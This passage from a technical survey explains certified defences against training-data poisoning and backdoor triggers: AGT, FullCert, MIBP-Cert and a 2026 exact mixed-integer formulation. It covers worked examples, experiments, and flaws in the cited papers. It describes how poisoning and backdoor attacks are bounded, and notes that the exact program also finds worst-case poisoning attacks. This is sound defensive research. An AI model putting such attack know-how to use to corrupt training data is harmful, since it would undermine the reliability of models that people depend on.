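2. It bounds the gradient of each example twice. The first interval, from Lᵢ to Uᵢ, assumes that example i is clean but that the parameters may be anywhere between their limits because of earlier poisoning. The second, from Lᵢ* to Uᵢ*, assumes that example i is poisoned as well.
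3. It combines these into one interval for the average gradient, allowing at most n examples to be poisoned.
4. It subtracts α times the largest possible gradient from the lower limit of each parameter, and α times the smallest possible gradient from the upper limit.

The third step is the main difference from FullCert. Poisoning example i can raise the upper bound on the gradient by Uᵢ* − Uᵢ. The attacker can do this for n examples, so the worst case is the n largest of these increases:

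upper bound = (1/b) · [ΣUᵢ + the n largest values of (Uᵢ* − Uᵢ)]

The lower bound uses the n most negative values of Lᵢ* − Lᵢ in the same way. AGT does this calculation separately for each parameter and can pick a different set of n examples each time.

The final limits are valid by induction over the training steps. If the limits contain every parameter value reachable before a step, the gradient interval contains every gradient that poisoned training could produce in that step, so the new limits contain every value reachable after the step.

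Suppose the one-weight model trains on ten copies of its example, x = 1 with y = 1, and the attacker may move one of the ten labels by 0.1. After the first step, w lies between 0.495 and 0.505. After the second, interval arithmetic bounds w between 0.7375 and 0.7625, while the true range is 0.7425 to 0.7575. If the attacker could move all ten labels, as FullCert allows, the interval would be the earlier 0.625 to 0.875, which is ten times as wide. With one poisoned label, interval arithmetic certifies the prediction against test shifts of up to 0.322. The true limit is 0.327, and without poisoning it is 0.333.

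The intervals still grow by the same factor at every step. With one poisoned label in ten, AGT can certify the unaltered input through step 9, compared with step 4 when all the labels can be poisoned.

The 2024 version of the theorem has a gap. Its threat model lets the attacker change the inputs of n examples and the labels of m others, but the bound sums over only max(n, m) examples. For example, the one-weight model at w = 0 has gradient −xy, which is zero for both (x, y) = (1, 0) and (x, y) = (0, 1). Increasing the first label and the second input by 0.1 makes the gradients sum to −0.2, but the bound allows both changes on only one example and so gives a minimum of −0.11. A sum over n + m examples would be valid. The proof assumes that at most n examples change in total, and the extended version defines the attacker that way, which closes the gap. The experiments all use a single number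 n and are probably unaffected.

### Why unlimited replacement needs clipping

An attacker who can insert any example can produce any gradient. In the one-weight model at w = 0, an example with x = 1 and y = 1,000 has a gradient of −1,000. The gradient's size has no limit, so the interval for the weight would be infinite after one step.

AGT deals with this by changing the training procedure. It cuts every entry of every example's gradient to the range from −κ to κ before averaging, for clean and poisoned examples alike. An inserted example can then contribute at most κ to each entry. The worst case for the upper bound is that the attacker removes the n examples with the lowest gradients and inserts n that contribute κ each:

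upper bound = (1/b) · [the b − n largest values of Uᵢ + nκ]

AGT's certificate against replacement holds only if the developer trained the model with clipping, so in this case Sosnin and colleagues are not quite right to present AGT as an analysis that leaves the training algorithm unchanged. Clipping is common elsewhere, notably in training with differential privacy, but there it usually limits the length of the whole gradient. Limiting each entry fits interval arithmetic better.

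The choice of κ matters in both directions. With ten copies of the example and one arbitrary replacement, two steps in the one-weight model give these lower limits on w:

| κ | Clean weight | Lower limit on w |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.575 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.453 |

With κ = 0.5, clipping slows honest training, and the clean model barely reaches the threshold of 0.5. With κ = 2, the inserted example has too much influence. Only κ = 1 gives a certificate, which covers test shifts of up to 0.13. In the medical experiment described below, Sosnin and colleagues found that a larger κ could raise certified accuracy but lower ordinary accuracy. The gain in certified accuracy fits this example. The loss of ordinary accuracy is surprising, because a larger κ distorts the clean gradients less, and they do not explain it.

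Removal needs no clipping, because the attacker can only take away gradients that AGT has already bounded. Of the cases Sosnin and colleagues compared on an artificial dataset of 3,000 points, removal gave the tightest certificates and replacement gave the loosest.

### What separate limits for each parameter give away

Suppose a model has two parameters and the batch has two examples, one of which the attacker may poison. Poisoning the first example can shift its gradient by (1, 0), and poisoning the second can shift its gradient by (0, 1). AGT picks the worst-case example separately for each parameter, so it uses the first example for the first parameter and the second example for the second. Its bound on the summed gradient therefore allows a shift of (1, 1), which poisoning a single example cannot cause.

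For a test input of (1, 1), the bound on the change in the output is twice the true maximum. With a thousand parameters, each most sensitive to a different example, the bound could be a thousand times too large. If the same example is the worst one for every parameter, the bound is not too large.

The attacker can reach both (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the smallest box that contains these points also contains (1, 1). Any method that stores one interval per parameter must therefore include (1, 1), however it computes the sum. Excluding that point requires a shape that can express a relation between parameters, such as "the two shifts add up to at most 1". The extended version of AGT allows such shapes in principle, by bounding chosen combinations of parameters as well as single ones.

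The bounds also get looser with each training step. Each step starts from the whole box, so it bounds gradients even at combinations of parameters that no attack produces, and this further overestimates what the attacker can do. Sosnin and colleagues say that useful guarantees therefore often require larger batches or fewer passes through the data than is typical.

### Linear bounds for uncertain weights

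AGT can bound the forward pass with plain intervals, as FullCert does, or with an extension of CROWN. Zhang and colleagues published CROWN in 2018 for trained networks with known weights.

Plain interval arithmetic does not track when two quantities depend on the same input, so its bounds can be too loose. Suppose two neurons each multiply the same input x by a weight between 0.9 and 1.1, x lies between 0 and 1, and the output is the first neuron minus the second. Each neuron lies between 0 and 1.1, so interval arithmetic puts the output between −1.1 and 1.1. The true range is −0.2 to 0.2, because both neurons use the same x.

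CROWN avoids much of this by working backward from the output. It writes the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden neurons, replaces each neuron with a linear function of the previous layer, and repeats this until the output is a linear function of the input. In the example, the coefficient of x is the difference of the two weights, which lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so the method finds the exact range.

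Activation functions such as ReLU aren't linear, so CROWN encloses each one between two straight lines that are valid over the neuron's possible inputs. To get an upper bound on the output, it uses the upper line where the neuron's coefficient is positive and the lower line where it is negative. Each coefficient is a single number when the weights are known, but an interval after poisoned training. If the interval is entirely positive or entirely negative, the same rule applies. If it contains zero, neither line gives a valid bound for every value in it, so Sosnin and colleagues use a constant bound for that neuron, which does not depend on the input.

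The extended CROWN is not always tighter than plain intervals, because the result of multiplying several interval matrices depends on which product is computed first. Suppose the first layer computes x₁ − x₂ exactly, the input is (2, 1), and the second layer's weight lies between 0.5 and 1.5. The forward calculation gives a neuron value of 1 and exact output bounds of 0.5 and 1.5. The backward calculation gives the two inputs coefficients of [0.5, 1.5] and [−1.5, −0.5], which lead to looser output bounds of −0.5 and 2.5.

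In tests on the energy data, CROWN gave narrower parameter intervals for deeper networks, while plain intervals were sometimes narrower for shallow, wide ones. Sosnin and colleagues therefore compute both in the other experiments and keep the tighter limit for each number. For the backward pass they use only plain intervals, since linear bounds on the softmax function can be orders of magnitude looser than the range of 0 to 1 that holds for any probability. For a network with k layers of d neurons, CROWN's computation per example grows as k²d³, compared with kd² for plain intervals.

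### From parameter limits to a joint certificate

After training, the developer has a box that contains every parameter value the attacker could have caused. Sosnin and colleagues prove that, for any measure of harm, the worst case over the box is at least as bad as the worst case over all poisoned datasets, because the box contains the parameters that the most harmful dataset produces. The developer can therefore bound the harm by analyzing one box instead of an enormous number of datasets, using existing tools for networks with uncertain weights.

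The measure of harm can be the average loss, if the concern is that poisoning ruins the model altogether, or the share of test inputs whose prediction falls outside a safe set S. The safe set may contain more than the correct answer. In a driving system, mistaking a lane marking for a person might count as safe, but mistaking a person for a lane marking would not.

A backdoor attacker can also change the test input. Let V(x) be the set of inputs that the attacker could turn x into by adding a trigger, for example all images within ε′ of x in ℓ∞. As in FullCert, one more forward pass, with the parameters ranging over their box and the input over V(x), gives lower and upper bounds on each class's score. A class is ruled out if its upper bound is below another class's lower bound. AGT certifies the prediction if all the remaining classes are in S.

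The resulting guarantee covers data poisoning and adversarial examples jointly. It applies to any dataset that differs from the given one within the threat model, with at most n changed examples in each batch. A model trained on such a dataset with the same starting parameters, data order and settings, including any clipping, gives a prediction in S for every input in V(x).

The certificate covers more than an ordinary backdoor attacker can do, since such an attacker usually uses one trigger and wants the model to behave normally without it. The certificate also covers attackers who choose a different trigger for each test input, know the final parameters, and do not need to hide anything.

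V(x) can be a set other than a small ball around x. For a sticker in a known position, the pixels under the sticker could take any brightness value while the rest stay fixed, and this set is still a box. Sosnin and colleagues did not test this, and their one backdoor experiment uses small changes to the whole image.

### Experiments

The main experiments use four datasets, and only one of them includes changes to test inputs:

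| Data | Parameters trained with bounds | Batch size | Poisoning | Test input changes? | Seconds per step, AGT / ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household electricity use | All; 1 hidden layer of 50 neurons in the main runs | 10,000 | Inputs and labels | No | 0.25 / 0.12 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | All; linear model on 32 features | 60,000 | Label flips | No | 1.6 / 1.1 |
| Retinal scans (OCTMNIST) | Dense layer of a small convolutional network | 6,000 | Inputs, labels, replacement | In one run, by the same ε as in training | 0.96 / 0.10 |
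| Road images | Dense layers of 100, 50 and 10 neurons | 10,000 | Labels | No | 53 / 42 |

The slowdown is modest except on the retinal scans, where AGT took almost ten times as long as ordinary training.

**Electricity use.** The model predicts a number, so the certificate is an upper bound on the mean squared error under poisoning. The bound loosened as n, ε or ν increased, but it remained informative even with n = 10,000, when the attacker may alter every example. Sosnin and colleagues also fixed n = 100 and ε = 0.01 and varied the network and training settings. Bounds were looser for wider and deeper networks, and tighter for larger batches because the same 100 poisoned examples make up a smaller share of the average. A higher learning rate sped up learning but made the bounds deteriorate faster.

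They also attacked this model to compare the bounds with the damage a real attack does. With n = 2,000 and ε = 0.02, they chose examples at random and altered them to push selected parameters in chosen directions. The poisoned runs stayed close to the clean one and well inside the AGT limits. The attack was simple, and a better one would have come closer to the limits, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap is due to loose bounds.

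In the digits experiment, the attacker can only flip labels. Because the images can be trusted, Sosnin and colleagues could safely compress each one to 32 features before training. They then trained for three gradient steps, each on the full dataset, and compared AGT with published results for two other methods. AGT did better than a version of randomized smoothing that covers only linear models and flipped labels, but only when the number of flips was small. Levine and Feizi's Deep Partition Aggregation, which trains many models on separate parts of the data and takes a vote, did better than AGT at every number of flips. It used 3,000 models and about 20 hours of computation, while AGT took a few seconds. AGT is also at a disadvantage with ten classes because its cross-entropy bounds are loose.

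In the retinal scan experiment, the task is to tell normal scans from abnormal ones. The network has two convolutional layers, with 16 and 32 filters, and a dense layer of 100 neurons. Sosnin and colleagues first trained it without one rare abnormality, drusen, using a method that makes the network insensitive to small changes in the input. They then trained only the dense layer, on batches of 6,000 scans, 3,000 of which showed drusen. They assumed that only the drusen scans could be poisoned, so the earlier training data and the convolutional layers count as clean.

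If the certified accuracy after fine-tuning falls below the model's accuracy before it saw any drusen, the guarantee no longer shows that the new data were worth using. This happened with about 500 poisoned scans per batch when the attacker could change only the inputs, at ε = 0.02, and with about 600, or 20% of the drusen scans in each batch, when the attacker could change only the labels. Certificates were weaker when the attacker could replace scans entirely. In a separate test, Sosnin and colleagues mislabelled random drusen scans as healthy. Accuracy fell significantly but stayed within the certified limits.

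Only the backdoor run has a joint certificate. In that run, the attacker can change test scans by the same ε as training scans. At ε = 0.009, certified accuracy dropped below 50%, the level of a coin flip, even without any poisoning. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, this ε is a little over two of the 256 levels in an ordinary image. Certified accuracy fell further as the attacker became stronger. Most of the difficulty therefore seems to come from the changes at test time rather than from training, and Sosnin and colleagues note that a tighter verifier at test time would give stronger guarantees.

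The radius is 90 times the one in FullCert's experiment on 1s and 7s, but this does not mean AGT is 90 times better. FullCert bounded every layer from the first step of training, while AGT started here from a trusted network already trained for robustness and bounded only the end of that network.

The driving model predicts a steering angle from a camera image. It has four convolutional layers with 24 to 64 filters, followed by the three dense layers in the table. Sosnin and colleagues trained it on five videos, then fine-tuned the dense layers on a sixth with difficult lighting. An attacker could have shifted the recorded angles in that sixth video. Fine-tuning improved the predictions on the new video. The certified error grew with the number of poisoned labels, at a rate that depended strongly on ν. One setting allowed 300 shifted labels per batch with ν = 0.01. Test images were fixed,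 so these certificates don't cover altered road scenes.

Whether poisoned inputs or poisoned labels do more harm depends on the task. In a two-class problem with a hidden layer of 128 neurons, five flipped labels produced bounds about as loose as 200 altered inputs, because a flip moves a label from 0 to 1. In regression, a label shift does less harm than an input shift of equal size, because the label enters only the backward pass, while the input affects both the forward and backward passes.

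### Interval, linear and mixed-integer bounds

The extended version of AGT tests how much precision the intervals lose. It writes training as an optimization problem that finds the largest or smallest value a given parameter can take, subject to equations that describe the data, the gradients and the updates. This problem is hard because some quantities are yes-or-no decisions, such as whether the attacker flipped a given label or whether a neuron is active, and others are products of two unknowns, such as a weight times an input.

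Sosnin and colleagues compared four versions. A mixed-integer quadratic program represents the binary decisions and the products exactly. A mixed-integer linear program keeps the binary decisions but replaces each product with linear bounds. A quadratic program keeps the products but lets each decision take any value between 0 and 1. A linear program makes both relaxations.

They used 128 points from the Two-Moons type of dataset and a linear classifier with ten parameters, trained for 14 steps. The attacker may flip one label. A solver can treat the 14 steps together or in shorter windows, with a fresh box of parameter limits at the start of each window. The table gives the total width of the ten parameter intervals, with the running time in seconds in brackets:

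| Method | Windows of 1 step | Windows of 5 steps | All 14 steps together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain intervals | 339.7 (2.2) | – | – |
| Linear | 311.3 (66) | 243.7 (86) | 207.7 (157) |
| Quadratic | 296.4 (4,418) | 233.5 (30,689) | 201.9 (33,157) |
| Mixed-integer linear | 207.5 (355) | 55.8 (58,724) | 16.6 (9,020) |
| Mixed-integer quadratic | 198.5 (290) | 52.2 (54,634) | 15.3 (3,240) |

The exact version gives intervals 22 times narrower than plain interval arithmetic but takes almost 1,500 times as long. Most of the narrowing comes from keeping the yes-or-no decisions exact, which narrows the linear bounds by 92%, compared with 3% for keeping the products exact. Part of the reason is that relaxing the decisions lets an attacker flip a tenth of each of ten labels instead of one whole label, and so choose a different mixture for each goal.

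Longer windows also help a great deal, because each new box discards the relations between parameters. However, the exact method did worse with windows of seven steps (a width of 65.1) than with five, probably because the solver reached its one-hour limit on some problems. Treating all 14 steps together gave the best result and was much faster than using windows of five.

On a problem this small, Sosnin and colleagues could also train a model for every possible flip. For each parameter, some flip reached the exact limit, so no method could narrow these intervals. A small gap remained between the inputs that the box could certify and the inputs that were safe, because different parameters generally reach their limits under different flips. Sosnin and colleagues closed that gap in 2026 by including the final prediction in the same optimization problem as the training.

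## MIBP-Cert: solving each training step exactly

FullCert and AGT bound a training step one operation at a time, and their bounds are loose mostly because they treat linked quantities as if they could vary separately. MIBP-Cert writes the whole step, from the training data to the updated parameters, as one optimization problem. A solver then finds the smallest and largest value that each parameter can take. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz introduced the method in *BiCert* (2024) and renamed it MIBP-Cert for the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2025. As in FullCert, the basic threat model lets an attacker shift every training input slightly but not change the labels.

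### A training step as an optimization problem

As in the exact version of AGT, the optimization problem contains products of two unknowns, and some unknowns can only be 0 or 1. The products make it bilinear and the mix of continuous and whole-number unknowns makes it mixed-integer, so it is called a mixed-integer bilinear program (MIBP). Solving one is NP-hard in general.

Lorenz and colleagues illustrate the method with a network that has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which both equal 1 in the clean data. With ε = 1, the attacker can set each anywhere from 0 to 2. One hidden neuron computes x₁ + x₂ and the other x₁ − x₂. Both pass through a ReLU, and the output is the second neuron minus the first.

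Interval arithmetic puts the first neuron between 0 and 4 and the second between 0 and 2, so it bounds the output by [−4, 2]. The output cannot reach 2, because the first neuron would have to be 0, which requires both inputs to be 0, and the second would have to be 2, which requires x₁ = 2. The true output is −2x₂ if x₁ is at least x₂ and −x₁ − x₂ otherwise, so its range is [−4, 0].

The program finds this range because it keeps x₁ and x₂ as the same unknowns throughout. Let u be the difference x₁ − x₂ and z its value after the ReLU. The encoding that Sosnin and colleagues use in their 2026 paper on exact certification adds a yes-or-no unknown a:

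u ≤ z ≤ u + 2(1 − a)  and  0 ≤ z ≤ 2a

The 2s appear because u lies between −2 and 2. The constraints force z = u when a = 1, meaning the neuron is active, and z = 0 when a = 0. The other neuron's input is never negative, so it doesn't need a variable like a.

To find the highest output, a solver first lets a take any value between 0 and 1. The maximum is then 1, reached at a = 0.5 with both inputs at 0, which allows z = 1. This is tighter than the interval bound of 2 but still too high. The solver then branches, solving once with a = 0 and once with a = 1. Both cases have a maximum of 0, so the true maximum is 0. With many neurons, the solver skips any branch whose relaxed optimum is no better than a solution it already has, a procedure called branch and bound. It handles products similarly, enclosing each one in linear bounds and splitting the range of a factor where those bounds are too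 loose.

The loss, the backward pass and the parameter update add more constraints of the same kinds. For a training example with label 1, the hinge loss is max(0, 1 − output), and its slope is −1 if the output is below 1 and 0 if it is above. The output can't exceed 0 here, so the slope must be −1, but the interval bounds allow any value from −1 to 0. All six weights still have the same range after the first step under either method, because every gradient can fall to zero for some allowed input. The program gives tighter parameter ranges once the old weights are uncertain too.

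### From one step to the next

For a network with m parameters, the solver runs 2m programs per step, one to minimize and one to maximize each parameter under the same constraints. The network in the Two-Moons experiments has 102 parameters, so each step takes 204 programs, each covering every example in the batch. MIBP-Cert keeps only the resulting lower and upper bounds, which form a box, and the next step allows any starting point in that box. Carrying the constraints over from step to step would make the whole calculation exact, but Lorenz and colleagues consider this computationally infeasible.

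The step is exact only if each function in it is piecewise linear, as ReLU and the hinge loss are. Other functions need linear bounds. For example, the sigmoid function lies between 0.25x + 0.48 and 0.25x + 0.5 for x between 0 and 1. Using more pieces makes the bounds arbitrarily tight. Convolutions are linear in each of their two factors, so they need no approximation.

After training, MIBP-Cert checks each test input by solving further programs in which the parameters can be anywhere in the final box. For each wrong class, the solver minimizes the correct class's score minus the wrong class's score. MIBP-Cert certifies the prediction if no minimum is negative. This check is tighter than FullCert's because both scores must come from the same parameters.

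### The one-weight model

In the one-weight model with two steps of size 0.5, the program uses a single unknown for the old weight w₁ throughout the second update, so it finds the true range of w, which has a radius of 0.075.

The result is not always exact. With two steps of size 1.5, the clean model and the true radius are again 0.75 and 0.075, but the second update is w₂ = −0.5w₁ + 1.5y. This is lowest when y is 1.1 in the first step, which makes w₁ as high as possible, and 0.9 in the second. The attacker can choose only one label for both steps, but the box doesn't record which label produced which w₁, so the program lets the label vary freely again in the second step. The computed radius is therefore 0.225, three times the true one. With step size 0.5, this problem does not arise because the same label is worst in both steps.

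| Step sizes | True radius of w | MIBP-Cert | Intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, then 0.5 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.125 |
| 1.5, then 1.5 | 0.075 | 0.225 | 0.525 |
| 1.5, then 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.275 |

The last row shows that the bounds can shrink. After the first step of size 1.5, every method has a radius of 0.15. With intervals, the radius can only grow. In the program, a higher weight also has a higher gradient, so the update lowers it more. This brings the two ends of the range closer together and reduces the radius to 0.125.

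### Do the boxes stay bounded?

Lorenz and colleagues argue that MIBP-Cert removes the divergence they found in FullCert. They reason that, for a convex loss, gradient descent moves every parameter setting in the box closer to its optimum, and the program tracks these moves exactly. In the one-weight model with step size 1.5, MIBP-Cert's radius levels off at 0.3, compared with a true value of 0.1, while the interval radius grows about 2.5-fold per step.

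With several weights, the argument has a gap, because settings that all move closer to the optimum can still need a bigger box. One example is linear regression with three features, where each feature has an average square of 1, the average product of any two is 0.8, and the step size is 0.5. Ordinary gradient descent converges. The new first weight is 0.5w₁ − 0.4w₂ − 0.4w₃ plus a term that depends on the labels. If each old weight is uncertain by r, the new one is uncertain by 1.3r, even if all labels are clean from then on. Because of the wrapping effect, the box grows by 30% at every step, although every point in it gets closer to the optimum in straight-line distance. MIBP-Cert only slows the growth, which would be 130% per step with interval arithmetic.

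In the extended AGT experiments, solving each step exactly and then enclosing the parameters in a new box, which is essentially what MIBP-Cert does, left the parameter intervals about 13 times as wide as solving all 14 steps together. Lorenz and colleagues report no divergence in practice, but their runs are short.

### Results for small shifts in the inputs

The main experiment uses Two-Moons, with ReLU networks of two layers and 20 neurons. The table gives certified accuracy, with the standard deviation across random seeds in percentage points in brackets:

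| ε | MIBP-Cert | FullCert | AGT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 83.3% (5) | 83.9% (3.6) | 83.8% (2) |
| 0.001 | 82.0% (5) | 82.2% (4.4) | 82.3% (3) |
| 0.01 | 81.4% (6) | 71.5% (11.2) | 69.0% (10) |

At the two smaller radii the methods perform practically the same, with MIBP-Cert nominally last. At ε = 0.01, MIBP-Cert is about ten percentage points ahead of FullCert and twelve ahead of AGT. The original table lists spreads between 0.02 and 0.10 for MIBP-Cert and AGT, but between 3.6 and 11.2 for FullCert. With 200 test points, the smaller numbers are almost certainly fractions, so the table above converts them to percentage points. Lorenz and colleagues cite the small spreads as evidence of much more stable training, but after conversion this holds only at ε = 0.01.

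The comparison with AGT is fairer than the one with FullCert. Lorenz and colleagues trained new AGT models in what they describe as an equivalent setup, with 20 hidden neurons and an attacker who can alter every example. But they copied the FullCert scores from their earlier paper, where they trained on 1,000 points for up to 100 passes. MIBP-Cert trained on 100 points in a single batch, typically for 5 to 10 passes, so it made only 5 to 10 updates. Some of its lead over FullCert may therefore come from having fewer updates over which the bounds can loosen.

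Lorenz and colleagues also compared the two methods on small tabular datasets. The task in Iris is to identify a flower's species from four measurements, and the task in Breast Cancer Wisconsin is to diagnose tumors from 30 features.

| Data | Test points | ε | FullCert | MIBP-Cert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris, two species | 25 | 0.1 | 88% | 100% |
| | | 0.2 | 76% | 92% |
| | | 0.3 | 20% | 40% |
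| Iris, three species | 25 | 0 | 84% | 84% |
| | | 0.01 | 68% | 72% |
| | | 0.02 | 64% | 68% |
| Breast cancer | 100 | 0 | 95% | 95% |
| | | 0.001 | 83% | 94% |
| | | 0.01 | 38% | 51% |

MIBP-Cert beats FullCert wherever there is any poisoning, but on the three-species Iris task it leads by only one flower, which is worth four points. The breast cancer result at ε = 0.001 is more convincing, since poisoning lowers MIBP-Cert's score by one point and FullCert's by twelve. At ε = 0.01 both methods do badly, which Lorenz and colleagues attribute to the larger number of features the attacker can alter.

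Neither method is better in every setting. Sosnin and colleagues report that incomplete certifiers, in which they include MIBP-Cert, FullCert and AGT, certified 0% of test points in all the settings of their 2026 paper. The datasets had 80 to 320 training examples, and the attackers could flip or shift labels or replace entire examples.

### Threat models beyond norm balls

Because the program accepts any linear, bilinear or yes-or-no constraint, it can handle changes to the data other than a small shift in every feature. Lorenz and colleagues demonstrate this on the National Poll on Healthy Aging, a survey of 714 American adults over 50. The model uses 14 categorical answers about health, sleep and employment to predict how often a person sees a doctor. The concern is unreliable data rather than an attacker, since some people skipped questions and others may have described their health too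 favorably.

The data encode a multiple-choice answer as a row of zeros with a single 1 at the chosen option. If the answer is missing, the program treats each entry as an unknown that is either 0 or 1 and requires the entries to add up to 1, so the missing answer can be any one option. Under over-reporting, a person who reported one of the better mental health grades may really belong to that grade or the next worse one. An interval method could cover these possibilities by letting each entry range from 0 to 1, but it would then also allow a person to have every grade at once, or none.

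| Assumption about the training answers | Predictions certified | Certified and correct |
|---|---|---|
| All accurate | 100% | 56.3% |
| Missing mental health answers could be any option | 98.6% | 56.3% |
| Any missing answer could be any option | 95.8% | 53.5% |
| Mental health may be over-reported by one grade | 91.5% | 50.7% |

Lorenz and colleagues define the last column as the share of certified predictions that are correct. But the numbers fit only as shares of all the roughly 71 test responses, which is the usual definition of certified accuracy. The model is weak, with 56.3% of its predictions correct, but the results are still useful to someone analyzing the survey. Missing mental health answers could have changed the prediction for at most one test respondent, and over-reporting for at most six, though the certificates do not show that any prediction would have changed.

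The program could also cap the number of poisoned examples by using one binary variable per example and limiting their sum, as Sosnin and colleagues do in their 2026 paper. The published MIBP-Cert experiments don't include such a cap.

### Running time

The number of yes-or-no unknowns is roughly the batch size times the number of neurons and classes. For the Two-Moons network with a batch of 100, this comes to about 2,200. In the worst case, the number of branches doubles with each additional one. In practice the solver needs far fewer, though the count depends heavily on the setting. Over the first two training steps, it explored these numbers of branches:

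| Batch size | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 36 |
| 100 | 116 | 174,552 |

At ε = 0.0001, the smallest radius tested, MIBP-Cert took an average of 19 seconds per pass over the 100 Two-Moons points, using up to 32 processor cores. FullCert took about 0.01 seconds and AGT 0.04. Lorenz and colleagues note that MIBP-Cert gets slower at larger radii, and that early passes are faster because the parameter ranges are still narrow.

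They also varied the size of the network, at ε = 0.01 and for a single pass. Going from two layers of 5 neurons to six layers of 5 raised the number of parameters from 27 to 147 and the time from 0.75 to 22.1 seconds. Widening two layers from 20 to 30 neurons raised the time from 4.79 to 27.7 seconds. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that training time corresponds roughly to the number of parameters, but in the first comparison the parameters increased about fivefold and the time about thirtyfold, which is closer to the square of the parameter increase. Some such growth is expected, because a larger network needs more programs and each program is larger.

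The MIBP-Cert paper suggests using the exact programs only where they help most, with faster bounds elsewhere. A solver can also stop early, because it always has a proven outer bound on the optimum. Using that bound would keep the certificate sound but make it looser.

### Adding a test-time box

The published MIBP-Cert certificate covers only poisoning. It guarantees the same prediction on a fixed test input for every allowed training set. This is narrower than FullCert, which the same three researchers designed to cover both poisoning and adversarial examples. In the health survey, for example, the MIBP-Cert certificate allows for people in the training data who over-reported their mental health, but not for a new patient who does the same.

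Extending the certificate would not change the training programs, because the parameter box does not depend on the test input. Only the final prediction program changes. In place of the fixed input x, it would have an unknown x′ for each feature, with the constraint

x − ε′ ≤ x′ ≤ x + ε′

The first layer would then multiply unknown weights by unknown inputs, as the training programs and the later layers already do. The certificate would be joint if the correct class still had the highest score in every case. The constraint could also describe a sticker in a known place or a misreported survey answer. Each test input would require its own extra computation.

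In the one-weight model with steps of size 0.5, the lowest output would be 0.675(1 − ε′). This stays above the threshold of 0.5 for shifts up to 0.259, which is the true limit, while FullCert's intervals certify only 0.143. With steps of size 1.5, the per-step box starts at 0.525, and the certified shift falls to 0.048 although the true limit is still 0.259. An exact program at test time therefore cannot make up for a loose parameter box.

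No published experiment appears to add a test-time box to MIBP-Cert. Sosnin and colleagues explain that letting the test inputs vary in their own exact program would give a backdoor certificate, but they do not include this in their experiments. A developer could also get a joint certificate without writing a new program by passing MIBP-Cert's parameter box to an existing method for networks with uncertain weights, such as FullCert's interval forward pass or AGT's extension of CROWN. This would be faster but give looser bounds.

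## One optimization problem for the whole of training and testing

MIBP-Cert solves each training step exactly, but its bounds are still loose because it keeps only one range per parameter between steps. In February 2026 Sosnin and colleagues avoided these ranges by putting the changes to the data, every gradient step and the test-set predictions into a single mixed-integer quadratic program. If a solver finishes the program, it has found the most damaging poisoning that the threat model allows and proved that none is worse. This makes it the first sound and complete method for models trained by ordinary gradient descent. Like AGT's certificates, the result holds for only one random seed.

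### What the program contains

Each training example i has a switch sᵢ, which is 1 if the attacker alters the example and 0 if not. The switches may add up to at most n. For small changes to the inputs, the program has the constraint

xᵢ − ε·sᵢ ≤ x̃ᵢ ≤ xᵢ + ε·sᵢ

where x̃ᵢ is the input that training actually uses. When the switch is 0, both ends equal xᵢ, so the input cannot change. In a two-class problem the label ỹᵢ is another 0-or-1 unknown, and it has to equal yᵢ unless the switch is 1.

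This attacker is more realistic than AGT's. The budget n covers the whole dataset, whereas AGT applies it to each batch. Because x̃ᵢ and ỹᵢ are the same unknowns throughout, an example used four times in training has the same poisoned value each time.

If the attacker can replace examples outright, x̃ᵢ ranges over a fixed region, such as the physically possible values of each measurement. The region must be bounded, but the developer does not have to clip gradients, which AGT requires.

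The rest of the program retraces training and testing:

- In the forward pass, every layer multiplies unknown weights by unknown inputs. Each ReLU neuron has an activation switch for every example at every step, with the same constraints as in the small network above.
- The hinge loss has one switch per example and step, because an example contributes to the gradient only while its loss is above zero.
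- The backward pass reuses the activation switches.
- The update produces new parameters, which enter the next forward pass as unknowns, still tied to the data by all the earlier equations.
- After the last update, each test input goes through the final network. A prediction switch is 1 if the output is at least 0, and 0 otherwise.

The switch constraints need a lower and an upper limit on each quantity, which interval arithmetic or AGT can supply.

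Two formulas in the paper contain errors. The first gives the slope of the hinge loss as −2ỹh, where h is the loss switch, so examples of class 0 would never change the weights. The correct slope is −(2ỹ − 1)h. The second, for the test error, counts correct predictions instead of wrong ones. Both are probably misprints, since the reported attacks do increase the error.

The number of switches grows with the length of training. The Iris experiment below uses each of its 80 examples four times. For a model with no hidden layer, its basic program needs 500 switches: 80 for poisoning, 80 for labels, 320 for losses and 20 for predictions. A hidden layer of 20 neurons would add 6,400 activation switches for training alone.

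### An attack and a certificate from the same run

The solver maximizes a measure of harm, such as the number of test errors. Any solution that satisfies all the constraints is a working attack. Its altered examples form an allowed dataset, which determines the gradients, parameters and predictions (apart from exact ties, such as a neuron whose input is exactly 0). Training on that dataset with the same seed will produce those errors.

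The certificate comes from the dual bound. During branch and bound, the solver keeps a list of open branches and solves a relaxed problem for each one, whose optimum is at least as high as the value of any attack in that branch. The dual bound is the highest of these optima or the value of the best attack found so far, whichever is higher. No allowed attack can exceed it, even if the user stops the solver early.

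Suppose a model gets all 40 test points right on clean data, the best attack found so far causes 6 errors, and the dual bound is 10 errors. Accuracy under the worst attack is then between 75% and 85%. A better attack or a tighter bound can narrow this gap, and if the two error counts are equal, the worst case is known exactly. FullCert and AGT give only an upper bound on the errors.

The program counts errors over the whole test set, so it also avoids the pessimism of certifying each test point against its own worst-case poisoned dataset.

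### The one-weight model

With two steps of size 0.5, the program contains the equations w₁ = 0.5y and w₂ = 0.5w₁ + 0.5y. With two steps of size 1.5, they are w₁ = 1.5y and w₂ = −0.5w₁ + 1.5y. Both pairs reduce to w₂ = 0.75y. Since y is a single unknown between 0.9 and 1.1, the solver finds the true range of w₂, 0.675 to 0.825, at either step size. The radius of this range is 0.075, compared with 0.225 for MIBP-Cert at step size 1.5.

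Including the test prediction in the same program also matters when there are several weights. In the AGT example with two parameters, using separate ranges doubled the computed largest change in the output at the test input (1, 1). The single program keeps the constraint s₁ + s₂ ≤ 1 when computing the output, so it gives the correct largest change of 1.

### Helping the solver

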